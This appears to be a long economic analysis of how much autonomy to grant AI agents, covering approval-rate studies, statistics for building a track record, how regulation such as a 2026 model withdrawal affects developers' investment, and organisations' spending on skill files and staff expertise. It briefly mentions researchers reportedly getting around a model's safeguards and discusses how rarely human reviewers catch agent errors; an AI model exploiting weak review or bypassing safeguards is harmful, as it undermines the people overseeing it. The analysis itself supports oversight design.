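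Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. A reviewer can judge a plan, and rejecting one can redirect a whole task. An agency that wants to supervise its system with little effort might do better to review the system's plan for a difficult permit than to approve each database search.

Anthropic says that auto mode users on its plans for organisations ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). These users chose auto mode, so they may already have been more productive or had work that suited it. Anthropic published no details of how it made the comparison, and it earns more when customers run its models for longer. Auto mode also still blocks some actions, so the comparison is between two kinds of reviewer.

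*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a small experiment by an independent researcher that allows a fairer comparison. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and 7 went beyond them. Yan randomly assigned people either to decide on every action themselves or to let a model approve routine ones and refer the rest to them.

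| | Person approves everything | Model approves routine actions |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for approval | 18 | 10 |
| Time spent on approvals (seconds) | 142.1 | 120.0 |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Unnecessary actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |

Removing eight requests saved about 22 seconds and made little difference to whether necessary work got done. Yan's groups had only 34 and 44 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The simulation also left out the time a system sits idle when nobody is there to answer it, which is probably the largest drawback of requiring approval.

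Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of unnecessary actions. They mostly chose the rule "ask me", then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions when the assistant asked. Yan recruited some of this group after the random assignment, which weakens the comparison, but the result still suggests that frequent requests can take up people's time without giving them much control.

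### What do other comparisons show?

The strongest randomized evidence is about forbidding AI entirely. In an experiment that began in August 2025, METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed AI on some programming tasks and forbade it on others. The experiment covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers who had taken part in an earlier study and 4% less for new recruits, but both uncertainty ranges included zero. The true savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. In the earlier study, which used tools from the first half of 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

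These results concern giving up AI, so they don't measure how much is lost by supervising it. An organisation can benefit substantially from a system that only advises. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an AI system that helps administrators manage the rules for who can log in to a company's systems. The administrators kept the decisions, and their accuracy rose by 48% on average. The trial did not test the system acting alone, so it is unclear how much more that would have added.

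Letting an AI act can help a lot when doing the work takes longer than deciding what to do. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares two Perplexity products, one that searches and answers and one that carries out whole tasks, using sessions that opened with nearly identical requests. The acting product worked alone for 26 minutes per session, against 33 seconds for search, and cut the estimated time to finish a task from 269 minutes to 36. But users chose which product to use, Perplexity sells both, and the products differ in more than their permissions, so the comparison probably overstates what a single system would gain from permission to act.

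*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on different degrees of supervision. It covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. For most tools, the study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as a percentage of the developer's previous level. Commits are small saved changes to code, and releases are finished versions of software.

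| Tool | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +35.9 | +11.0 | +10.2 |
| Agents that work alongside the developer | +109.1 | +65.5 | +20.3 |
| Agents that work alone on an assigned task | +33.6 | +71.8 | – |

Agents working alongside developers account for most of the gain in commits. In pull requests, which agents can create themselves, agents working alone add about as much as those working alongside developers. Limiting agents' ability to work alone could therefore sacrifice much of the gain or fairly little of it, depending on whether pull requests or commits matter more. These categories don't match permissions exactly, because a developer can work alongside an agent and automatically approve all its actions.

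Some of these increases may reflect busy periods in which developers both worked more and tried new tools. When Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a programming tool without AI, they found a lasting 23% increase in commits. They had no matched comparison group for the agents working alone, so those figures are less certain.

The gains shrink on the way to finished software because people still have to review and release it. In their model, the output of one stage combines with human effort at the next, and the two are poor substitutes for each other. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output grows by a factor of

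$$\left[\theta A^{-3} + (1-\theta)\right]^{-1/3}$$

where θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one, and the exponents follow from their estimate of how poorly the two substitute. With θ at 0.5, twice as many drafts raise finished output by 21%, and even unlimited drafts raise it by only 26%. For the permit agency, letting the system draft more freely would then achieve little while officials still had to sign everything. The required signature would be the expensive limit. But the study doesn't measure how many bad releases human review prevented, so it can't show that removing the review would be worthwhile.

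Other evidence suggests that extra autonomy may bring only temporary gains. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that did not. Agents brought a large early increase in speed only where they were the project's first visible AI tool. Projects that already used AI in their code editors saw small or short-lived gains. In both groups, automated warnings about code quality rose by roughly 18% and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by 39%. A limit that keeps AI in the editor might therefore sacrifice little speed and avoid some later repairs.

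Comparisons based on who happened to be supervising can mislead in either direction. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (2026) examined whether projects were more likely to accept an AI agent's pull request if a person had helped write it. This at first appeared true for four of five agents, but no agent showed a clear effect after the analysis accounted for the project and the number of commits in the request. People may give agents more freedom on easy tasks or in well-run projects, which would make freedom look more useful than it is.

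### How many successes justify trust?

Suppose the permit agency will let its system issue routine permits alone once it is confident that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is p and cases are independent, the chance of n permits in a row without an error is (1−p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the agency needs this chance to be no higher than 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

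| Error rate to rule out | Permits needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A single error raises the number of permits needed to show an error rate below 1% from 299 to 473. Even if the system made no mistakes and learned nothing after the first day, the agency would still need hundreds of cases to find out how reliable it is.

Utah is building a record of this kind for prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes a pilot in which a system from Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review its decisions for the first 250 patients before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. According to Healthesystems, they review those for the next 1,000 patients after the system has acted, so the checks continue without holding it up. By the formula, 250 cases without an error would rule out an error rate above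 about 1.2%. Fortune (2026) describes the threshold as 250 renewals for each category of medication, which would require a much longer record but reveal more about each category.

The system needed no authority to start building this record. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A disagreement isn't always the system's error, but 9% is too high to call the record clean.

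How much a supervised record shows depends on how many errors the reviewers catch. If they catch half, 299 permits without a correction rule out only an error rate above about 2%. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, the same record rules out only a rate above about 7%. An agency can check its reviewers by occasionally slipping in a draft with a known mistake, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

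The agency also has to decide what error rate it can accept. Suppose reviewing a permit costs r, a bad permit does L in harm, a share p of permits are bad, and reviewers catch a share c of those. Review pays for itself only if pcL is greater than r. If r is $50 and L is $10,000, reviewers must catch more than one bad permit per 200 reviewed, on average. If they review 598 permits without catching one, the agency can be 95% confident that their catch rate is below 1 in 200.

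But this shows only that the reviews aren't worth their cost. When reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, the system could still be making mistakes in up to 3.7% of permits. The agency might need better reviews or tighter limits on what the system handles, even though the record appears to support giving the system more discretion.

Reliability on long tasks has to be measured separately from reliability on single steps. A system that gets 99% of its steps right would complete a 20-step task without an error only 82% of the time. Left alone, it might notice and repair some of its errors, or it might build on them. A reviewer who corrects each step prevents both, so even thousands of approved steps don't show which is more common. To rule out a failure rate of 5% on whole tasks, the agency would need 59 unassisted successes.

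California requires evidence of this kind for self-driving vehicles. Manufacturers must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A light vehicle needs 50,000 miles in each phase. If no serious crash happens in the driverless phase, those miles rule out only a rate above about one serious crash in 17,000 miles, so the requirement can reveal common failures but not rare ones. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) adds that manufacturers must have their permits modified after certain changes, so a good record doesn't automatically cover a changed system.

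## Do developers now carry the incentive to invest?

Comparisons between supervised and unsupervised AI assume that the model is already trained and the customer decides only how much to let it do. The developer decides whether to train the next model, pays for the training, chooses which skills to train and collects the revenue. A developer trains a model to handle permits because it expects agencies to be free to use one, just as the permit official read old files because she expected to make the decisions herself. If the analogy holds, the incentive effect still exists for AI, but it acts on the developer instead of the model.

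### When is a model worth training?

Suppose a model costs 10 to train. If customers could use it for everything it does well, it would earn 15 after the cost of running it. If revenue is proportional to s, the share of uses that regulators and customers allow, training pays when

$$15s > 10, \quad\text{or}\quad s > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

The developer therefore trains the model only if it expects to be able to sell more than two thirds of the uses.

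The effect of a limit depends on when the developer learns of it. Suppose the developer expects no limits and trains the model, and a regulator then allows only 40% of uses. Revenue falls to 6, so the developer loses 4 overall. It keeps selling because the 10 it spent on training is gone and 6 is better than nothing. The model's chemistry skill is unchanged, and all of it is available immediately if the regulator lifts the limit a year later. But if the developer expects the same 40% limit when it plans a successor, it won't train one. Tight control of a human expert causes a lasting loss by preventing her from building skill, while tight control of AI does so by deterring developers from training new models.

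Some limits weaken the incentive far less than others. This table assumes that the model earns its 15 evenly over one year before a better one replaces it.

| Limit the developer expects | Expected revenue | Worth training at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for 19 days | 14.2 | Yes |
| Delay of 30 days for a government review | 13.8 | Yes |
| 20% chance of a permanent ban | 12.0 | Yes |
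| 40% chance of a permanent ban | 9.0 | No |
| Only 60% of uses allowed | 9.0 | No |

A delay probably costs more than this in practice, because a new model is most valuable while it is ahead of its rivals. But a short, predictable delay matters far less than a serious chance of never selling the model.

Developers also choose how much to spend, so a limit on use can weaken the next model without cancelling it. Suppose every doubling of training spending adds the same amount to what a model could earn. Revenue is then s × b × ln(I), where s is the share of uses the developer expects regulators to allow, b is a constant and I is the spending. The most profitable choice is I = s × b. If the developer expects regulators to allow half as many uses, it spends half as much, and the next model loses the earning potential that one doubling would have added.

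### One customer's limits and everyone's limits

The official's incentive to learn depended on her own agency. A developer sells the same model to many customers, so no single agency has that much influence over the developer's incentive to invest. If 1,000 equal customers each bring in 0.015 and the permit agency halves its use, revenue falls from 15 to 14.9925. If all 1,000 halve their use, revenue falls to 7.5 and the developer has no reason to train a successor. Each agency can therefore ignore its own effect on the next model, but the limits they set may together determine whether anyone trains it.

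Very large customers are an exception. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, two business customers account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. In the example, losing both would leave 12, which is still enough.

In Becker's terms, a model's knowledge of chemistry is a general skill. Many customers can use it, so the developer doesn't depend on any one of them. But this doesn't protect the developer against a regulator whose decision covers the whole market.

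In 2026 the US government limited Anthropic in both ways. In February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and by June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows to other systems, as Fortune (2026) reported. But Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business* puts government contracts at less than 1% of the company's annual revenue. Anthropic warned investors that the government's attitude might also put off commercial customers. Unless that happened, losing federal business would hardly affect the decision to train another model. The second limit applied to every customer at once.

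### The withdrawal of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily show the government their most advanced models before release. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which was on general sale, and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic may have had as little as ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening. It began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July.

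The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official said the government had acted only after begging the company for hours to cooperate.

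The immediate loss of revenue was probably modest. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $17 billion in the third, or about $127 million and $184 million a day. At those rates, Anthropic's entire revenue over nineteen days would be between $2.4 billion and $3.5 billion. Its other models stayed on sale, so its immediate loss must have been much smaller, although any customers who left for good would add to the total.

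Revenue growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The withdrawal is unlikely to explain the drop, because nearly all of its nineteen days were in the second quarter, when growth was faster. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives other reasons for the slowdown, including stronger competition from OpenAI and customers' dislike of Fable's data retention rules.

The order probably mattered more for what developers came to expect. Lee (2026) explains in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that people first wondered whether the government was singling out Anthropic. Then OpenAI, under government pressure, released GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted organisations before anyone else could use it. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that this restricted release lasted two weeks. The administration finished its framework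 in August but kept it secret, and in October Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still didn't know which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only.

### Bargaining after the money is spent

A developer has little bargaining power once its model exists. Suppose a regulator will allow every use in return for a concession that costs the developer 8. Refusing would mean losing 15, so the developer agrees and keeps 7. But it has already spent 10 on training, so it ends up 3 worse off than if it had never trained the model. A developer that foresees this doesn't train it, and the regulator gets neither the model nor the concession. If the regulator had asked for less than 5, it could have had both. The same hold-up problem kept the official from learning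 a skill only her agency could use.

The regulator's demand may be reasonable. Suppose the concession is a security measure that costs 8 and is worth 9 to the public. Together, the model and the measure are worth 24 and cost 18. But the developer pays the whole 18 and receives only 15, so it doesn't go ahead.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same argument about government review before release. It says that when a developer needs only official approval to start earning revenue, an administration can demand concessions. These may begin as sensible safety measures and later become political. De Mooy thinks developers have probably calculated that resisting the government would hurt them more than complying.

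The June episode partly fits this pattern. In the letter lifting the controls, the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 could go only to approved American organisations. Anthropic made these commitments when it had already paid for the models and could not sell them. But officials may have been worried only about cyberattacks, and Anthropic was already monitoring for misuse, so the new commitments may have added little to its costs. The promise to coordinate on future models matters most for investment because it affects models Anthropic has not yet paid for.

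A regulator could avoid the hold-up problem by stating its demands before training, provided developers can rely on them. The Atlantic Council recommends legislation because a later administration can easily undo executive measures. De Mooy suggests keeping the tests secret but publishing the thresholds that trigger a review, as export rules long did by naming the strength of encryption they covered. Anthropic also says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a clear process set out in law.

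Publishing the rules early can allow an investment that uncertainty would prevent. Suppose training costs 10, and the regulator is equally likely to allow every use, which would earn the developer 15, or only a fifth of them, which would earn it 3. The developer expects to earn 9 on average, so it doesn't train the model. If the regulator announces its decision first, the developer trains the model when every use is allowed and makes a profit of 5. An early announcement can also prevent investment. If the stricter rule would allow 40% of uses, the average is 10.5, and a developer that doesn't know the decision trains the model. A developer that learns of the stricter rule in time does not. The regulator may be content with that outcome, which avoids spending 10 on a model that would earn only 6.

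No regulator can sensibly promise to allow a model regardless of what it turns out to do. Anthropic told investors that it may discover some capabilities only after deployment and then have to withdraw, retrain or modify the model at significant expense. But the regulator can commit to a test without promising a result. In the example, the developer would accept any chance of a ban below one in three.

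### How much one developer has at stake

Anthropic's filings to sell shares to the public, in October and November 2026, give an unusually detailed picture of what a developer spends and what it expects to earn. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* used the October filing to estimate how the company divided its spending on computing, in billions of dollars:

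| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All computing | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access (at most) | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | 1.20 | 5.93 |

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and its own use of its models, more than twice what it spent on serving paying customers.

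These figures allow a rough comparison with the two-thirds threshold. After the costs of serving customers, partners' fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue, or $10.75 billion. The $5.93 billion for research and training computing was 55% of that, so by this measure the company could have lost a little under half its sales and still covered that computing. But the measure leaves out researchers' pay and other overheads. Total operating expenses in the second quarter were $10.6 billion against revenue of $11.6 billion, which leaves far less room for a fall in sales. Spending in early 2026 also mostly paid for models that would earn money later, so the relevant figure is the revenue the company expects from those models.

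Anthropic evidently expects a great deal from its investment. By November it had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, or roughly thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It must pay for much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. The largest contracts alone would average an estimated $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, more than twice the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* warns that revenue rises and falls with customers' use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed. A limit on use would therefore reduce the company's income faster than its costs.

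Anthropic sped up its commitments after the June withdrawal, though it would have had good reason to slow them if the withdrawal had made it much more pessimistic about future limits. Its minimum purchase commitments had grown from about $55 billion to $266 billion in the first half of the year. Over the next four months or so, it signed another $245 billion, although this figure includes leases and the earlier ones don't. Investors weren't deterred either. In November they paid $83 a share, above the price range the company had set a week earlier, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the sum raised at a record $81.3 billion.

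So one severe but short limit didn't stop investment. This doesn't show that expected limits have no effect, since Anthropic might have committed even more without the withdrawal. The government had also lifted the controls before Anthropic signed most of those contracts, and the company couldn't serve all the customers it already had. Nor does this case show how a lasting ban would affect investment.

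The risks listed in the filing are weaker evidence. Anthropic warned that restrictions like those of June could recur. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes two more warnings, that limits on deployment could shrink the company's market and that competitors in less regulated places might develop their products faster. But companies have legal reasons to list anything that might go wrong, and Anthropic's list runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*), so the inclusion of a risk doesn't show how much it affects decisions about training.

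The company also claims motives other than revenue. On the day its shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to spend as long on training and deployment as it took to be confident that its systems were safe, whatever the business or political pressure. The founders hold 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders can't easily overrule them. A developer with a mission resembles Gailmard and Patty's zealot, who cares about results as well as pay. Such a developer might train a model at a loss, or decline to train a profitable one.

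### What studies of other industries add

Direct evidence that expected rules can discourage investment comes from France, where many labour regulations begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (2023), by Philippe Aghion (co-author of the model of formal and real authority), Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen, finds that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below that threshold. These firms also respond to new demand with fewer inventions, since success would make them grow and bring them under the rules. Using a model fitted to the data, the paper estimates that the regulations reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%.

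Firms with just under 50 employees aren't yet subject to the rules, so the study measures how firms respond to a limit they expect. But the regulations raise the cost of employing people, whereas the limits on AI restrict what customers may do with a product. A French firm can also avoid the rules by staying small, while a leading AI developer has no comparable way to avoid limits on AI unless those limits apply only above a certain level of capability. In that case, some developers might aim for just below that level.

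The study also found that the lost innovations were mainly incremental. Firms that expect growth to raise their costs have little reason to pursue a small improvement, but a breakthrough can still be worthwhile. If AI developers behaved similarly, moderate limits would delay minor updates more than major new models. But this is only an analogy, and a new model costs far more than a typical French patent.

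Permission to deploy also gives a developer data. Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), model firms whose products improve as customers use them. Depending on the market, what a firm learns from one customer improves the product for all customers or only for that one. Cursor's live training improves the product for all its customers, while notes about one agency's rivers improve it only for that agency.

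The data from each permitted use makes that use worth more to the developer than the customer pays. Suppose that full deployment would produce data worth 3 for the next model, on top of the 15 in revenue. The developer then needs only 10/18, or about 56%, of uses to go ahead. But a limit then reduces both the income that pays for the next model and the experience that would improve it. Some of that experience concerns safety. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards, which it can't fully learn about from tests before release.

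An organisation's need to keep its people motivated can reduce its investment in AI. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans study an organisation that can let either a person or an AI system make a decision. The AI's choice may be closer to what the organisation wants, but a very reliable system would take so many decisions away from the person that she would stop learning. An organisation that needs her effort may therefore deliberately invest less in making the AI reliable. This result is theoretical, and the paper doesn't test it on real organisations. It implies that customers who want to keep their own experts motivated may pay developers less for reliability.

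### Would developers invest anyway?

A developer can profit from a model that it never sells. If using the model in its own research is worth 4, the developer in the example needs only 6 from customers, and the share of permitted uses can fall to 40%. There is good evidence that internal use matters. As thezvi describes it, Anthropic plans to have its models help build their successors, and the company told investors that it would lose to rivals if it didn't achieve this. It also runs all its computing as one shared pool, and customers want more computing than it has. When a limit on deployment stops the company from serving them, it can use some of the idle machines for research, so the limit could even speed up training for a while.

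But internal use has its own limits. Models that only help build other models must still lead to something the company can sell, or it will eventually run out of money, which could take a long time. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments in September, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that it would receive about $79.4 billion from the share sale. Together, these sums are three times the commitments due over the following year. Regulators can also restrict internal use; the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

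Even if one restricted developer invests less, its rivals may keep investing, because they gain its customers and so have more reason to train models. The world may then lose little AI capability. Restricting every American developer could likewise send customers and investment to companies abroad. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, argues that the US limits on release threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. OpenAI brought out further models after the restricted release of GPT-5.6, which is some evidence that investment continued, but it had probably paid for much of their training before June. RANE's argument about China is a forecast, and nobody has measured how much investment moved.

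Uses that involve little discretion also bring in revenue, which weakens the assumption that a use is either allowed or worthless. Suppose a model that may only advise earns 60% of what it would earn acting alone. If regulators require supervision for a share 1 − a of uses and leave the rest free, training pays when

$$15\,[\,a + 0.6(1-a)\,] > 10$$

This holds for any a above one sixth, but without revenue from supervised uses the threshold is two thirds. The evidence is fairly strong. Anthropic earned its $11.6 billion in the second quarter, before it began making automatic approval the default in Claude Code. Some customers had already switched off manual approval, and the company doesn't publish revenue by degree of supervision. Still, developers clearly invested huge sums while many people were approving AI actions one at a time. Requiring a signature on each permit would weaken the incentive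 to invest in the next model much less than banning AI from permit work would.

Finally, limits that depend on reliability may change what developers invest in more than how much. Suppose a model costs 10 to build and earns 15 unless it fails a safety review, which would ban it permanently. Spending 1 more on safety cuts the chance of failure from 30% to 5%. This raises the expected profit from 15 × 0.7 − 10 = 0.5 to 15 × 0.95 − 11 = 3.25, so the developer does the extra work. But if officials ban 30% of models for reasons unrelated to safety, the same spending turns an expected profit of 0.5 into a loss of 0.5. Both policies ban the same share of models at first, but only the one tied to safety gives developers a reason to improve it.

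The standard also has to be achievable. Anthropic says that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and that withdrawing models over narrow weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If so, extra spending can't reduce the chance of a ban, and the developer can only cut back or hope for leniency.

There is less evidence that limits redirect investment in this way. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the company, government bodies and outside testers spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards. Anthropic also accepted that its data retention rule would put off some customers. It may have done this to avoid restrictions, but it also had safety concerns and feared that misuse could damage its reputation. The possibility of lawsuits should encourage similar spending. However, Anthropic told investors that the entire insurance industry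 might be unable to provide enough cover for the worst accidents. A company can't pay out more than it has, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent larger harms.

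## What must the organisations that use AI invest in?

Developers have little reason to teach a model relationship-specific expertise, such as knowledge of one agency's promise about one river. If an AI system takes over the drafting, someone at the agency still has to find the promise, write it down and store it where the system searches. The permit official used to learn such things in her own evenings, but now the agency has to use staff time for this work.

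### Turning local knowledge into files and tests

Before the system can draft a sound permit, the agency has to give it access to monitoring data and old correspondence, some of which may still be on paper. Officials have to document procedures they have never written down. Someone then has to turn these into skill files, build tests from past applications, and rearrange the work so that officials see difficult cases early instead of when the permit is ready to sign.

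The agency can't download most of this. Li and colleagues counted about two million skills in public collections. One may well explain how to read a table of discharge limits, but none will mention the promise. They also found that short, focused sets of skills worked better than exhaustive ones, so the agency shouldn't load its whole archive. Good files can make up for a weaker model. GLM 5.1 with skills passed 58.4% of the study's tasks, while GPT-5.5 without skills passed 51.5% in the same harness.

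An AI system can write some of the files itself if it has tests to check them against. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent studied records of its attempts at a task, proposed one or two changes to a skill file and tried them out. A separate reviewer rejected changes that did nothing or that nobody could use. The agent could try at most four versions of each skill. The resulting skills gave a pass rate of 60.7% on 83 tasks, compared with 56.4% for skills written by people. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the models that did worse with skills they had written themselves had no trial results to learn from.

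Automated writing therefore makes good tests more valuable. A program can score a coding task, but a test for permits needs the official, who can tell which past decisions were right.

### What firms gain from the extra spending

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI raised labour productivity by 4%, using survey data on more than 12,000 European and American firms from 2019 to 2024. Firms that adopt AI tend to be larger and more innovative already, so a simple comparison with other firms would attribute the effects of those advantages to AI. The study instead assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms and used that rate to estimate the effect of AI.

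AI raised productivity more in firms that also invested in their staff and data. Spending an extra 1% of the firm's total assets on training added about 5.9 percentage points to AI's effect on productivity, and spending the same amount on software and data added 2.4. Spending on machinery, research or reorganising the business made no measurable difference to the effect.

A percentage point of total assets is a lot to spend on training, though. The method accounts for firms' choice to adopt AI but not their choice to train people, so good management may explain part of the result. The survey question also covered big-data analytics as well as AI, in years when few systems could carry out a whole task.

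Firms with fewer than 50 employees had no measurable gain from AI, while those with 250 or more gained 7.9%. One likely reason is that files and tests cost about the same to build whether they are used for 50 permits a year or 5,000.

Earlier investments seem to help too. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) analysed what companies tell investors on earnings calls. In 47% of the calls with evidence that the firm had adopted generative AI, the firm credited earlier experience with machine learning or analytics, and in 44% it credited existing data systems. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) finds that public firms with more organisational and software assets were more likely to adopt ChatGPT Enterprise.

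Organisations can get some of the necessary knowledge from outside. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a field experiment with 515 startups, in which some firms received information about how others had reorganised production around AI. Those firms found 44% more uses for it. An agency could likewise learn from other agencies how to reorganise permit work, though it would have to find out for itself what promises it has made.

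### Is it worth paying for if the system may only advise?

Suppose an official needs 5 hours to write a permit and 1 hour to check a draft from an AI system. If the draft is unusable, she has to write the permit herself. Without local files, 40% of the system's drafts are usable, so a permit takes her 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 hours on average. With the files, 80% are usable and the average falls to 2 hours. If the files take 600 hours to build, the official saves that much time after 300 permits, even though the system never decides anything.

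Suppose the system may issue routine permits alone once it has the files. Half of all permits are routine, and its drafts of these are always sound. Of its other drafts, 60% are usable, so the official spends 3 hours on each of those permits. Her average over all permits falls to 1.5 hours, so the files now save 2.5 hours per permit and break even after 240 permits. An advice-only rule therefore reduces the saving by a fifth. This changes whether the files are worth the investment only if the agency expects between 240 and 300 applications before they go out of date.

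The advice-only rule matters more when checking is slow. If checking a draft took 3 hours, the agency wouldn't use the system without the files. The files would then save 1 hour per permit under the rule, compared with 2.5 hours if the system could issue routine permits. If officials sign drafts unread, better drafts save no staff time, so the agency may see no reason to pay for them.

Unlike the official or the developer, the agency usually sets the limit itself. It can build the files while the system only advises, use the checked drafts as a track record, and relax the limit later. If a regulator sets the limit, the agency can't count on being able to relax it.

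Managers' attitudes to delegation may matter as much as the hours saved. Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes a working paper by Colaiacovo and Koning on 199 startup founders. The working paper suggests that AI adoption depends as much on founders' willingness to delegate as on what they believe models can do. A director who never intends to delegate may not ask how many hours the files would save.

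### What users still need to know

Even with good files, organisations need staff who understand the work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model used each transcript to rate the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely the user gave directions, what she asked Claude to check, and which of them tended to correct the other. An accountant who had never used the programming language could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to enforce.

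Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Success counted as verified when there was evidence such as passing tests or committed code. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' still reached verified success. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, subject and estimated value in the same month, so the gap isn't just a result of experts picking easier types of work.

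Understanding the problem mattered more than being a programmer. People in software occupations reached verified success in about 30% of sessions, compared with about 26% for everyone else.

The study's main weakness is that models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so a user whose session goes smoothly may look more expert than she is. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the results.

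Users with more expertise also tended to give the model more latitude. Overall, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and left Claude about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert, compared with 5 from a novice. Much of that gap reflects differences in the tasks, models and users. After Anthropic adjusted for these, each step up the expertise scale was associated with 9% more actions, or roughly 40% more from bottom to top.

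An agency that stops training its officials because the model can already answer the chemistry questions may get less from the model. But most of the gain in success came between the novice and intermediate levels, so the agency probably needs staff with a sound working knowledge of permits more than a few great experts.

### Who keeps what the system has learned?

When the official retires, the agency loses her knowledge of the river unless she has written it into a file. But writing it down weakens her bargaining position. Becker argued that employers pay extra for specific skills to keep workers from leaving, and the agency has less reason to do so once everything is in the file. She may therefore leave things out unless the agency rewards her for writing them down.

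The agency can also become dependent on its AI supplier. Suppose its notes work with only one supplier's model, and rebuilding them for another would cost $60,000. The supplier can then charge almost $60,000 more than a rival before switching saves the agency money. This is the hold-up problem again, with the agency in the official's position. Harvard's account of the startup experiment includes a related warning that a firm that commits to one AI provider too early may get stuck with the wrong platform.

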